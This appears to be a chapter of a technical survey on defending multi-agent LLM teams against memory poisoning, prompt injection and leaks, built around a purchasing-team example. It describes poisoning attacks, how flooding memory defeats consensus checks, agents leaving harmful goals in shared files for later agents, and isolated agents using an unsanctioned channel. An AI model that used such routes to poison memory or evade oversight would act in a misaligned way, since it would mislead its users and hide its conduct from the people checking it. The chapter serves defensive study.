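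A team often needs to share some records and keep others private. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for systems in which several people use several agents. Each user has a private store, and a shared store holds records that others may use. Every record permanently lists its time, user, contributing agents and the resources those agents used, such as databases or tools.

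Two sets of permissions determine who can read a record. One lists the agents each user may use, and the other lists the resources each agent may access. When agent a works for user u at time t, the records potentially available to it are

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }.

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to record m, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents user u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources agent a may access at time t. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set.

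Suppose the researcher writes a note based on a web page and the company's contract database. The buyer is allowed to read the web but not the contracts, so it cannot read the note. Permissions apply when the note is read, not when it is written, so if the company later withdraws the researcher's access to the contracts, the researcher can no longer read its own note.

A read policy can narrow the selection further, for example by keyword. Separate write policies determine what goes into the private and shared stores, and can remove names or other sensitive details first. Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed this version of access lists for agent memory in 2025, although a later survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls such lists unexplored.

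These rules limit who may read secrets, but the false supplier approval isn't secret. It came from the public web, which almost any agent may access, so almost any agent may read the note about it. Far fewer agents could read a note based on confidential contracts. The least reliable material can therefore reach the most agents. To contain the false approval, the system also has to restrict who may write to the records the buyer relies on.

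### Namespaces in practice

To set up such restrictions, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, depending on the work. Each part gets a namespace, a path much like a folder name. The program can insert the user's identifier into the path at each call, so every user automatically gets a separate section.

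Each agent runs under an access policy that lists the namespaces it may use. If the agent requests any other namespace, the memory service refuses, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. AWS accepts shared namespaces for material such as product information or a team's working notes if the operator has chosen to share them, but it warns against sharing by default.

The purchasing team could divide its memory like this:

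| Namespace | Who may write | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| User's rules | The program that receives the user's messages | All three agents |
| Claims from the web | Researcher | Researcher and orchestrator |
| Approved suppliers | Purchasing department staff | All three agents |
| Orders | Buyer | All three agents |

With this arrangement, the researcher cannot add the false supplier to the approved list, and no agent can edit the $500 rule. The buyer never reads the researcher's web notes directly. But the orchestrator can read the false claim and repeat it in a message to the buyer, because namespaces restrict access to stored records, not messages between agents. The buyer would itself have to check the approved list before ordering.

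### Private and shared memory in 13 configurations

Experiments can help determine whether a team should keep its agents' memories private. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues compared 13 configurations: a lone agent, six stars that divided the work differently, a chain and a mesh of four specialists, and four versions of the star and mesh with more memory. In two of these last four, each agent could reread its own earlier reasoning, while in the other two, all agents could see everyone's actions, observations and reasoning.

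The researchers tested six models as agents in a web browser, three on a desktop computer and two on programming tasks. They gave each configuration 100 harmful requests and 42 ordinary tasks in the browser, 44 harmful and 50 ordinary on the desktop, and 160 harmful and 50 ordinary in programming. The harmful requests, such as writing a fraudulent email, came from the user. The study did not test prompt injection, poisoned memory or hostile agents inside the team, so it cannot show how far private memory would limit the spread of the false supplier approval.

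These are the results for teams of specialists running GPT-4o:

| Environment and topology | Harmful tasks completed, private memory | Harmful tasks completed, shared memory | Ordinary tasks completed, private memory | Ordinary tasks completed, shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 33.0% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 8.0% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| Programming, star | 17.5% | 23.8% | 48.0% | 38.0% |
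| Programming, mesh | 20.6% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the browser mesh, shared memory raised ordinary task completions from 34 to 41 out of 42 and harmful completions by only one in 100. Keeping memory private there would have lost a lot of useful work for almost no gain in safety. In the programming star, private memory was better on both measures. Sharing it reduced ordinary completions from 24 to 19 out of 50 and raised harmful ones from 28 to 38 out of 160.

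Many of these differences are small. The desktop mesh, which Hagag and colleagues present as the clearest case of shared memory increasing harm, went from six harmful completions to eight. Models scored the outcomes. The researchers checked 10% of the logs that their main review had not corrected and disagreed with 7% of the scores. They corrected these errors, but similar ones probably remain in the other logs.

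GPT-4o's teams completed none of the ordinary desktop tasks, so the results from newer models are more informative. With GPT-5.4, shared memory reduced completed tasks from 11 to 3 out of 50 in the star and from 14 to 2 in the mesh. Letting agents reread only their own reasoning had a similar effect, with 6 completed in the star and 2 in the mesh. The extra text may therefore have caused much of the drop, whichever agent wrote it. In the browser, where GPT-5.4 completed at least 95% of ordinary tasks with private memory, sharing made no difference.

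### When separation weakens safety

A lone GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. Four specialist agents arranged in a star completed 31%, and two in the same arrangement completed 38%. The specialists were also slightly better at ordinary browser tasks, so someone choosing a system on usefulness alone would have picked the more dangerous one.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to each specialist seeing only a fragment of the task. Each time the orchestrator called a specialist, the software gave that specialist a fresh context containing only the latest instruction. In one example, the lone agent refused to send an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain confidential information. In the star, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, the subject and the text, and another to click "send". Each step looked like ordinary office work, and neither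 specialist refused.

This explanation is incomplete, because the orchestrator saw the whole request and the star still refused only 45 of the 100 harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75 for the lone agent. Of the tasks that got past planning, the lone agent completed 10 of 25 and the star 31 of 55. Much of the increase therefore came from the planning stage, before any specialist could object. Giving all the agents a shared history didn't reduce harmful completions, which went from 31% to 33%. An orchestrator prompted to divide up work may pay less attention to whether anyone should do it, as Hagag and colleagues also suggest.

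Delegation alone reduced harmful completions in the browser but increased them in programming. When the browser orchestrator passed its plan to a single general-purpose executor, the team completed 5% of harmful tasks, half the lone agent's rate. In programming, the same arrangement raised the rate from 9.4% to 14.4%. The safest topology also varied. Of the three, the mesh had the lowest rate in the browser (7%), possibly because each agent saw the overall goal, but the star had the lowest in programming (17.5%). The programming chain, which passed work from design to coding, review and testing, completed 42.5% of harmful tasks. Hagag and colleagues think this sequence made harmful requests look like normal specifications to the later agents.

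Some newer models completed far fewer harmful tasks. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any configuration, GPT-5-mini at most 5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 1.2% in programming, but on the desktop it completed 11.4% as a lone agent and between 6.8% and 15.9% in teams. Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B showed the same weakness as GPT-4o in the browser. When two specialists replaced the lone agent, Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. Hagag and colleagues attribute these differences between models to safety training, but the experiment did not vary safety training separately.

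AgentSys also gives its workers very little context, but they mainly extract information, and when one tries to change something, a validator with access to the user's request checks the call. The specialists in the browser star could send an email or submit a form without such a check. For the purchasing team, this suggests giving little context to the agent that reads web pages and more to the one that spends money. The buyer needs the user's original request and the $500 rule, even if it never receives the pages behind a recommendation.

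### Checking that the boundary holds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Operators therefore need to check that agents are actually isolated in practice.

Tests should cover more than the memory system, because agents may have other ways to leave information for one another. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, and some agents recorded those goals for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead. A boundary around the purchasing team's memory would also have to cover the team's shared documents and any website where one agent can post and another can read.

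AWS recommends alarms for any attempt to read another namespace and for unusually frequent writes by one agent. It also advises operators to simulate memory poisoning and check whether the planted entry crosses a boundary. In the purchasing team, operators could put a harmless marked statement in the researcher's notes, then search for it, or a paraphrase of it, in the buyer's memory, prompts and files.

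## Checking memories when they are written and retrieved

Separate stores limit which agents a false entry can reach, but a memory system still has to control what goes into each store and what comes out. It can check an entry when an agent saves it, when a search returns it, or both.

### One check per entry or one per use

A check made when a memory is written runs once and can keep a bad entry out permanently. As *MemPoison* (2026) points out, the check can use only the candidate entry, the channel it came through and the current contents of memory. It cannot account for how the team will use the entry later. A false note that a supplier is approved does little harm if the user asks for a list of local suppliers, but a lot if the buyer is about to place an order.

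A check at retrieval can take the current task into account and catch entries that the check at writing missed, but it has to run again every time a search returns the entry. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a check at writing, puts the delay at about two milliseconds per entry. It contrasts this with A-MemGuard, a retrieval check that requires computation for every query, and more of it when more memories are retrieved. A retrieval check may also have less evidence, because the memory system often stores a short extract instead of the whole message.

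Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, compared checking memories at writing and at retrieval in a single agent that answered questions about long conversations. There were no attacks, so every rejection was a false alarm. A model that screened messages before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 (0.4%). When the same model screened retrieved memories, it dropped 2.2% of those it judged and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, the content justified only two of the rejections. The retrieval check had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the experiment could not rule out a loss of up to 2.6 points. Token use rose by 3.0% with the retrieval check and by 1.5% with the check at writing. However, the retrieval check never received the user's question, so it lacked the main advantage of checking late, which is knowing what question the memory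 will be used to answer.

A check that reads only a memory's text is unlikely to recognise a plainly worded falsehood, whether it runs when the memory is written or when it is retrieved. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening system that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of 360 plainly worded false memories. Those memories made up 1.2% of the store but removed two-thirds of its value to the agent.

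### MAPLE-Guard's four gates

Most tests of such checks involve single agents. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, tested teams whose agents had private memories and could also share entries. Their system calls no model to judge an entry. It uses fixed text patterns and the entry's recorded history to compute a risk score

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈,

where each of the eight signals lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The entry's source has a weight of 0.24 and its recorded path through the system 0.20. Other signals cover claims of past success, wording that resembles an instruction, and phrases that might trigger an attack. Each entry also has values for trust, hazard and usefulness, which change as the team completes tasks.

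When an entry is written, the system rejects it if it contains passwords or other credentials. It quarantines an entry, storing it but keeping it inactive, if r is at least 0.50 and the entry's source or path is also suspicious. It also quarantines some entries that combine a doubtful source with a claim of success, or high hazard with low trust. If an entry merely looks like an instruction, the system keeps the original text, adds a notice above it that the entry is unverified, and lowers the entry's trust.

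At retrieval, the system ranks entries by relevance, usefulness and trust, with penalties for risk. It blocks entries that are inactive, that the agent may not read, or that have an r of at least 0.48. If no memory is similar enough to the task, the agent works without one.

Promotion, which moves an entry from one agent's private memory to the team's shared memory, has the strictest rules. The system refuses to promote an entry and quarantines it if r is at least 0.34, trust is below 0.62, hazard is at least 0.50, or the entry came from an external source.

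Before another agent reuses a shared entry, the system checks that the agent is allowed to read it and that the entry is still active. It does not apply a new risk threshold, and it skips these checks in teams whose agents read the shared store directly.

These rules give mixed results for the purchasing team. Suppose the researcher saves "supplier approved" from the web page. With the published weights, the note scores about 0.25: 0.24 × 0.85 for its source, 0.20 × 0.18 for one recorded step from outside, and 0.02 × 0.5 for default trust in its writer. If its trust and hazard start at moderate values, the system saves the note and lets the researcher retrieve it. The promotion gate then keeps it out of shared memory because it came from outside, but the gate would block every web price for the same reason. If the note said "verified supplier" instead, the system would quarantine it at once,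 because "verified" is on the list of success claims and "approved" is not.

### Results with and without an attack

Xiong and colleagues combined five benchmarks with one attack each:

- exam questions (MMLU) with false reasoning planted through ordinary queries
- questions about long user histories (LongMemEval) with fake records of past experience
- choosing actions in simulated apps (AppWorld) with poisoned records of tool use
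- commonsense questions (CSQA) with injected prompts
- tool-using tasks (InjectAgent) with hostile text that arrives through a tool

Each team had eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, and worked for three rounds. In the table below, a harmed answer is a final answer from an honest agent that retrieved a poisoned memory and then failed the task. This differs from attack success because the agent may have failed in a way the attacker did not intend. A task counts as correct if at least half of the honest agents got it right, except in CSQA and InjectAgent, where more than half must. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with MAPLE-Guard.

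| Benchmark and model | Harmed answers, under attack | Tasks correct, under attack | Tasks correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 89.5% | 88.5% → 87.0% |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3.5-122B | 38.2% → 0.9% | 54.0% → 74.3% | 64.5% → 71.5% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-122B | 34.7% → 0.2% | 42.5% → 99.8% | 99.0% → 100.0% |
| CSQA, Qwen3.5-122B | 37.7% → 23.6% | 68.3% → 79.5% | 80.1% → 81.5% |
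| InjectAgent, Qwen3.5-122B | 20.6% → 4.9% | 79.8% → 98.3% | 97.0% → 97.9% |
| MMLU, Gemma 4 31B | 75.1% → 5.8% | 22.0% → 56.2% | 56.5% → 55.0% |
| LongMemEval, Gemma 4 31B | 67.8% → 0.7% | 38.2% → 42.3% | 34.2% → 32.8% |
| AppWorld, Gemma 4 31B | 68.8% → 0.0% | 24.1% → 95.3% | 75.1% → 80.4% |
| CSQA, Gemma 4 31B | 28.7% → 21.8% | 75.1% → 78.7% | 81.5% → 83.5% |
| InjectAgent, Gemma 4 31B | 84.4% → 56.1% | 14.8% → 33.3% | 45.8% → 46.8% |

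Harmed answers fell in all ten cases and almost disappeared in most of the tests on the first three benchmarks, but with Gemma on InjectAgent, more than half of the answers were still harmed. Without an attack, seven of the ten results improved, and the largest loss was 1.5 points. The attack results are averages over stars, chains and trees (in which messages pass up and down a hierarchy), while the tests without an attack used randomly connected teams. Subtracting one column from the other would mix the effects of the attack and the topology.

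Removing hostile entries from memory does not always restore a team's work. PIGuard, a trained detector, screened retrieved memories for prompt injection. With Gemma on AppWorld, it cut harmed answers to 0.3%, but the team got only 24.8% of tasks right, about the same as with no defence. On InjectAgent with the same model, PIGuard was clearly better than MAPLE-Guard, with 60.5% of tasks correct against 33.3%. Using both systems can work better than using either alone. On LongMemEval, Gemma's teams got 69.6% right with both, 55.4% with PIGuard alone and 42.3% with MAPLE-Guard alone.

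To test how much the gates before and after retrieval contribute, Xiong and colleagues also ran Gemma on AppWorld with the same scoring rules applied only at retrieval. Correct tasks fell from 88.4% to 65.0%, and harmed answers rose from 0.1% to 21.6%. The chain topology had the largest drop in correct tasks, from 82.5% to 41.8%. Each topology had a single run of 200 tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. In a separate test on LongMemEval, removing the promotion gate lowered correct tasks from 73.6% to 60.0%, more than removing any other gate did, probably because one promoted entry can reach the whole team.

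### What MAPLE-Guard depends on

After each task, MAPLE-Guard used the benchmark's answer key to raise or lower its trust in every memory the team had used, whether or not that memory had affected the result. When the researchers removed this feedback, correct tasks on AppWorld fell from 88.4% to 67.7% and harmed answers rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. Few working teams have an answer key, so the results without feedback are probably a better guide to what they could expect. The purchasing team, for example, would eventually find out whether the chairs arrived, but a delivery would not prove that anyone had approved the supplier.

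The system also needs accurate records of who wrote each entry and where it came from. An attacker who could forge these records might get past every gate, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this. In the CSQA tests, they set some of the records using their knowledge of which agents were hostile, which a real operator would not have. They also tested each benchmark with only one attack, so MAPLE-Guard's poor results on InjectAgent could be due to the tasks or the attack. The attackers did not know about the defence, so they had no reason to word their entries to stay below its thresholds.

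The benefit was much smaller in large teams. With 50 randomly connected agents, harmed answers fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. The system seems to take little compute to run, since it needs no extra model calls. In a small audit with five tasks per benchmark, it reduced token use by 35.0% on MMLU and 27.8% on InjectAgent.

*MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, also suggests that continuing feedback is useful. Its method attaches the results of verifying an agent's past runs to the memories made from them. These results then influence what the agent retrieves, merges and archives. The method beat the best earlier memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Filtering entries once, when they were written, accounted for only part of the gain.

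### Agreement between memories

A-MemGuard, developed by Wei, Yang and colleagues, checks for disagreement among the memories that a search returns. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the system derives a separate line of reasoning from each memory and measures how far each line diverges from the consensus. It filters out the memories that diverge and saves what went wrong as "lessons" for later decisions. Because each memory is compared with the others returned, the same memory may pass in one search and fail in another.

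A-MemGuard needs several similar memories to compare. An adaptation of it in *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison when there is only one record. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argue that the method doesn't suit memories that store facts, because a supplier's name or an email address has no line of reasoning to compare.

Consensus checks also fail if an attacker can create the consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant a few entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent false ones. If four of the purchasing team's notes repeat the web page's claim and one note from the purchasing department contradicts it, the system would tend to drop the department's note.

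Figures for how much A-MemGuard reduces performance are less certain. According to Bhowmik, its developers report a minimal loss of usefulness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. However, the survey attributes the system to different authors and describes it as a check made before memory is updated, so the survey's figures need confirming. The average loss of usefulness could also be small even if the system often dropped correct minority memories, since most questions don't depend on them.

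### Patterns in who wrote what

Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated attacks in the metadata of memories rather than their text. When a search returns a batch of entries, MemShield checks whether the same writers produced many of them, whether they arrived in a burst, and whether they came from overlapping contexts. It flags batches with clear signs of coordination without calling a model, sends borderline batches to a model to judge, and lets the rest through.

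The judge's threshold comes from tests on harmless examples. The resulting limit on the false alarm rate is

α + 1/(N + 1) ≈ 0.082,

where α is the chosen error rate and N the number of harmless examples used to set the threshold. The second term shrinks as N grows. Guarantees of this kind hold on average, and only if later harmless batches resemble those examples.

Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks with four models, three search methods and four datasets. MemShield raised median recall, the share of attacks detected, from 0.30 to 1.00 and needed 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. Its effect on useful memories depends on its false alarms. If a purchase involves ten searches and MemShield wrongly flags 8.2% of harmless batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.918¹⁰, or about 57%, assuming the errors are independent.

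In the purchasing team, an honest researcher could easily produce suspicious patterns by saving 30 notes about chairs in ten minutes, but the single note about the approved supplier would show no sign of coordination. The method seems better suited to large memory stores with many writers than to a small team in which one agent does all the reading.

### Trust scores that fade

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested trust scores on a single agent that answered questions about hospital patients. All users shared the agent's memory, and the attacks tried to make it confuse one patient with another. The defence gave each candidate entry a score between 0 and 1, based on a model's assessment, comparison with known correct answers, and searches for dangerous code or known attack phrases. It stored entries with high enough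 scores and lowered those scores as the entries aged. A retrieval filter then excluded entries whose scores had fallen below a threshold (0.5 in the simulation).

The results depended heavily on which model did the scoring. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and scored none above 0.4. This kept hostile instructions out but left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, including 54 that contained hostile instructions. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have produced the same decisions. The retrieval filter would have let all 82 through because it relied on the same mistaken scores.

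Lowering trust over time doesn't solve this, because it affects true and false entries alike. If trust fell by 5% a week and entries expired below 0.5, for example, an entry that started at 1.0 would last 14 weeks. A hostile entry could do harm throughout that time, and a user's correct delivery address saved on the same day would expire along with it.

A defence that rejects every memory also discards legitimate ones, which may themselves protect against attacks. In the same study, 62% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when its memory was empty. With six legitimate entries in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, this fell to under 7%, apparently because the search tended to retrieve the legitimate entries instead of the malicious ones. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories at a time instead of three. The experiment used only one pair of patients.

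### A checklist for personal assistants

*When Agents Remember Too Much* is about single assistants that read email and calendar invitations. Torres and colleagues sent hostile messages to five memory systems, each running with four models. Without a defence, the systems stored about 98% of the attacks, and stored attacks influenced later behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three alternative policies for writing. The loosest asks a model whether the entry is likely to be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties between 0 and 1: the entry's utility u, the reliability of its information r, how identifiable and trusted its origin is (o), and its type t, which is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. It stores the entry only if

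0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

The condition on the right is meant to stop dangerous entries, but it can never reject a plain fact, because t is 0 for plain facts. The false supplier approval would also pass the other condition if the model rated it essential, since it would score 0.6 even with a reliability of 0.

The strictest policy uses seven scores, on which higher always means safer or more useful. It rejects an entry at once if the score for vulnerability, which reflects the potential for harm, is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

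F = 0.6C + 0.4N,

where C averages the scores for sensitivity and source trust, and N those for freedom from contradiction, absence of instructions, verifiability and likely future use. Entries with F below 0.4 fail. A second model then looks for signs that the attack manipulated the first one.

All three policies can work with a retrieval screen. A model reviews each retrieved memory and drops it if it is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or comes from an untrusted source and contains instructions or claims that nobody can verify.

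The strictest policy let through an average of 15% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The middle policy was far weaker, letting through about 70% even with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, the models with which it worked best. When Torres and colleagues combined the strictest policy with the retrieval screen, the share of attacks that changed an agent's behaviour averaged less than 12% with the three larger models and 20% with Llama. These figures are for attacks phrased as polite statements of fact, which were the hardest to detect. When prompted to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 85% of attacks worded as orders but only 6% of the polite ones.

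To measure usefulness, the researchers gave each assistant a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested its answers and tool use. For the memory system they report in most detail, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the F1 score for answers by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. Tool-use accuracy stayed roughly level. The exception was again Llama, which blocked so many legitimate memories under the loosest policy that its answers got worse. ExpeL, a system that stores records of past actions, also tended to perform worse as the policies became stricter.

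The attackers did not know about AM-Sentry. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. The tests included events that changed during the week, such as postponed deadlines, but the reported scores average these with events that stayed the same. A policy could therefore lose many of the changes and still appear to do little harm.

### Microsoft's checks for M365 Copilot

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects the memory of M365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The company says classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove hostile parts before Copilot writes anything to memory. It also says it designed Copilot to run a "Task Adherence" check on every explicit memory write, which compares the attempted write with what the user wanted.

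Copilot records memory updates in the customer organisation's audit logs. Security staff can search these updates, combine them with other records and set up alerts. Microsoft aims to make memories traceable from the document Copilot processed, to what Copilot saved, to the later conversations the memory influenced. Staff could then find the page that a false supplier approval came from, but only after Copilot had saved the approval to memory.

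Microsoft's guiding principles call for treating retrieval as a "risk decision" and re-evaluating each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering, but Microsoft doesn't describe a specific check that does this. It also publishes no rates for attacks stopped or legitimate memories lost, so readers can't compare Copilot's protection with that of the systems above.

### Why strict thresholds discard new information

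New information often looks suspicious because it may contradict what memory already contains, come from an unfamiliar source, and have nothing to confirm it yet. For example, a manufacturer may correctly announce on its website that it has discontinued the chair the purchasing team plans to order, while several older notes in memory list the chair as available.

The strictest AM-Sentry policy could discard this notice but save the false supplier approval. Suppose the model gives the notice a passing score for vulnerability and 0.5 for sensitivity. It gives 0 each for source trust, freedom from contradiction and verifiability, and 1 each for containing no instructions and future use. Then C = 0.25, N = 0.5 and F = 0.35, so the policy discards the notice. If the false approval gets the same scores, except 1 for freedom from contradiction because nothing in memory contradicts it, N rises to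 0.75 and F to 0.45, so the policy saves it.

No cut-off would fix this. A cut-off of 0.5 discards both entries, and one of 0.3 saves both. At the original 0.4, the buyer would try to order a discontinued chair from a supplier nobody had approved. These scores are invented, and a model might well reject the approval as too risky, but the same problem arises whenever a check treats agreement with existing memory as a sign of truth.

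Information from a trusted source has a better chance of being accepted. If the user announced that the chair was discontinued, source trust would be 1 and F would rise to 0.65, despite the contradiction. Quarantine does less damage than deletion for everything else, because the team can still recover the entry. The orchestrator could ask the user or the purchasing department about the discontinued chair before the buyer orders it, and activate the note once someone confirms it. This takes people's time, so such questions are best reserved for entries that could change an order.

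## Auditing the messages between agents

Checks on stored memory do not cover claims that one agent sends directly to another. For example, the orchestrator might repeat the false supplier approval in its instructions to the buyer. An auditor that reads these messages might catch the claim before it reaches the buyer.

### What an auditor reads and what it can do

An auditor that reads one message at a time can act before each message is delivered, but it lacks context. "Order 12 chairs from the approved supplier" looks like ordinary office work on its own. An auditor that reads the whole record of the task can notice that the approval first appeared on a web page and that the user wanted to be asked about large orders. Reading the whole record takes more tokens, and the record is complete only when the work is done.

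An auditor can also trace which agents influenced others. If three agents change their answers after receiving messages from the same agent, that sender deserves a closer look even if each of its messages seems harmless. The team's structure also matters, since *NetSafe* (2025) reports that hostile content spreads more easily in larger and more densely connected teams.

Once the auditor has raised an alarm, the system can respond in several ways:

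| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log the message | Nothing changes until someone reads the log | A reviewer loses time |
| Warn the recipient | The recipient may treat the claim with caution | The recipient may distrust a true statement |
| Block or rewrite the message | The claim does not arrive | The team loses useful information |
| Cut the sender's links | Later hostile messages do not arrive either | The team loses everything else the sender had to offer |
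| Replace the sender | The hostile agent is gone | The team loses the agent's knowledge and unfinished work |

### Leaks that the final answer does not show

The simplest audit reads only the team's final answer to the user. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much leakage of private information this misses. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration, and ran them with five models in teams of one coordinator and one worker. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, of which the task needed three. They counted a run as leaking if an agent passed on a field the task did not need, even if only to the other agent.

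By this strict standard, the final answer leaked in 27.2% of 4,979 runs, and messages between the agents leaked in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. Since 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere, an audit of the final answer alone would have missed about three in five leaking runs. The paper understates the problem when it describes output audits as missing 41.7% of violations, because that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

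Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large, and all five models leaked more in messages than in final answers. The choice of scenarios also mattered. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the main test's higher rate to its attacks, but its harmless scenarios leaked at 69.3%, so attacks cannot explain the difference.

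Filtering only the final answer does not stop leaks in the messages between agents. In one comparison, such a filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks between agents stayed at 31%. Searching for known markers and formats, such as credit card numbers, found only 18% of the leaks in a labelled test set, because the agents had mostly paraphrased. Adding a model that judged meaning raised this to 93%.

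### Why most alarms can be false

Hostile messages are probably much rarer than careless ones, and this makes them harder to audit. Suppose that a team sends 10,000 messages, of which 10 are bad. An auditor catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It then flags 9 bad messages and 0.02 × 9,990, or about 200, good ones. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f),

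where r is the share of messages that are bad, d the share of bad messages the auditor catches, and f its false alarm rate. Here the result is 9/209, or about 4%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested their model judge at several thresholds on 200 labelled pieces of conversation, half of them leaks. The last two columns of this table apply the judge's error rates to the 10,000 messages above:

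| Threshold | Leaks missed | False alarms | Bad messages flagged, of 10 | Good messages flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8% | 12.4% | 9.7 | 1,239 |
| 0.72 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 9.3 | 480 |
| 0.80 | 14.6% | 2.1% | 8.5 | 210 |
| 0.85 | 21.3% | 1.2% | 7.9 | 120 |

Even at the strictest setting, the judge flags about 15 good messages for every bad one. It is far more useful for the problem it was built for. If half of all messages leaked something, a judge that caught 90% of leaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the other messages would be right about 98% of the messages it flagged.

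A second auditor could review the 209 flagged messages. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would also flag about 8 of the bad messages and 4 of the good ones. Two language models given the same text are likely to share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Blocking or logging

At 40 messages per purchase, 10,000 messages cover 250 purchases. If the auditor blocks every message it flags, it stops nine bad messages but also disrupts about 55% of harmless purchases, or nearly 140, by blocking at least one message in each. This follows from the earlier calculation for a 2% false alarm rate. If the auditor only logs the messages it flags, the team loses no messages, and someone who spends two minutes on each alarm needs about seven hours to read them all. But by then the buyer has received the nine bad messages and may have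 paid.

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested how blocking private data affects leaks and task success in 120 scenarios. Their program masked private fields that the recipient did not need, in both messages and memory. Leaks inside the team fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, a drop that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2 points. Most of the failures occurred in tasks where the agents had a legitimate reason to share the information. Two-thirds of the scenarios included an attack, so the success rates do not reflect benign tasks alone. The program also had the benchmark's list of which fields each task needed, and few companies have such a list.

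The purchasing team could log most messages and hold only those that tell the buyer to place an order. With one such message per purchase, a 2% false alarm rate would delay about five harmless orders out of 250. To judge these messages properly, the auditor would need the record behind them, since the order itself doesn't show where the approval came from. Warnings might be a reasonable compromise between logging and holding messages, although general warnings made agents in the simulated laboratory described earlier refuse many harmless requests. It is unclear whether warnings on a few flagged messages would have the same effect.

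### Looking for the hostile agent in a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, audit the whole team after each round of discussion. Their system represents the team as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow for each route a message can take. It converts each agent's statements into a list of numbers h_i that reflects their meaning, and does the same with the messages along each arrow, e_ij. A graph neural network, a model trained on data of this shape, then updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours:

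h_i ← COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ij) for every agent j that sends to i}).

Here ψ combines a neighbour's numbers with the messages on the link, AGGR pools the results from all neighbours, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own numbers. After several updates, h_i reflects the messages agent i sent and received. A final step turns h_i into a probability that the agent is under attack.

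When the detector flags an agent, the system blocks all messages from that agent to the others for the next round, though the agent can still receive messages. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on labelled conversations between agents running GPT-4o-mini and used it on other models without retraining.

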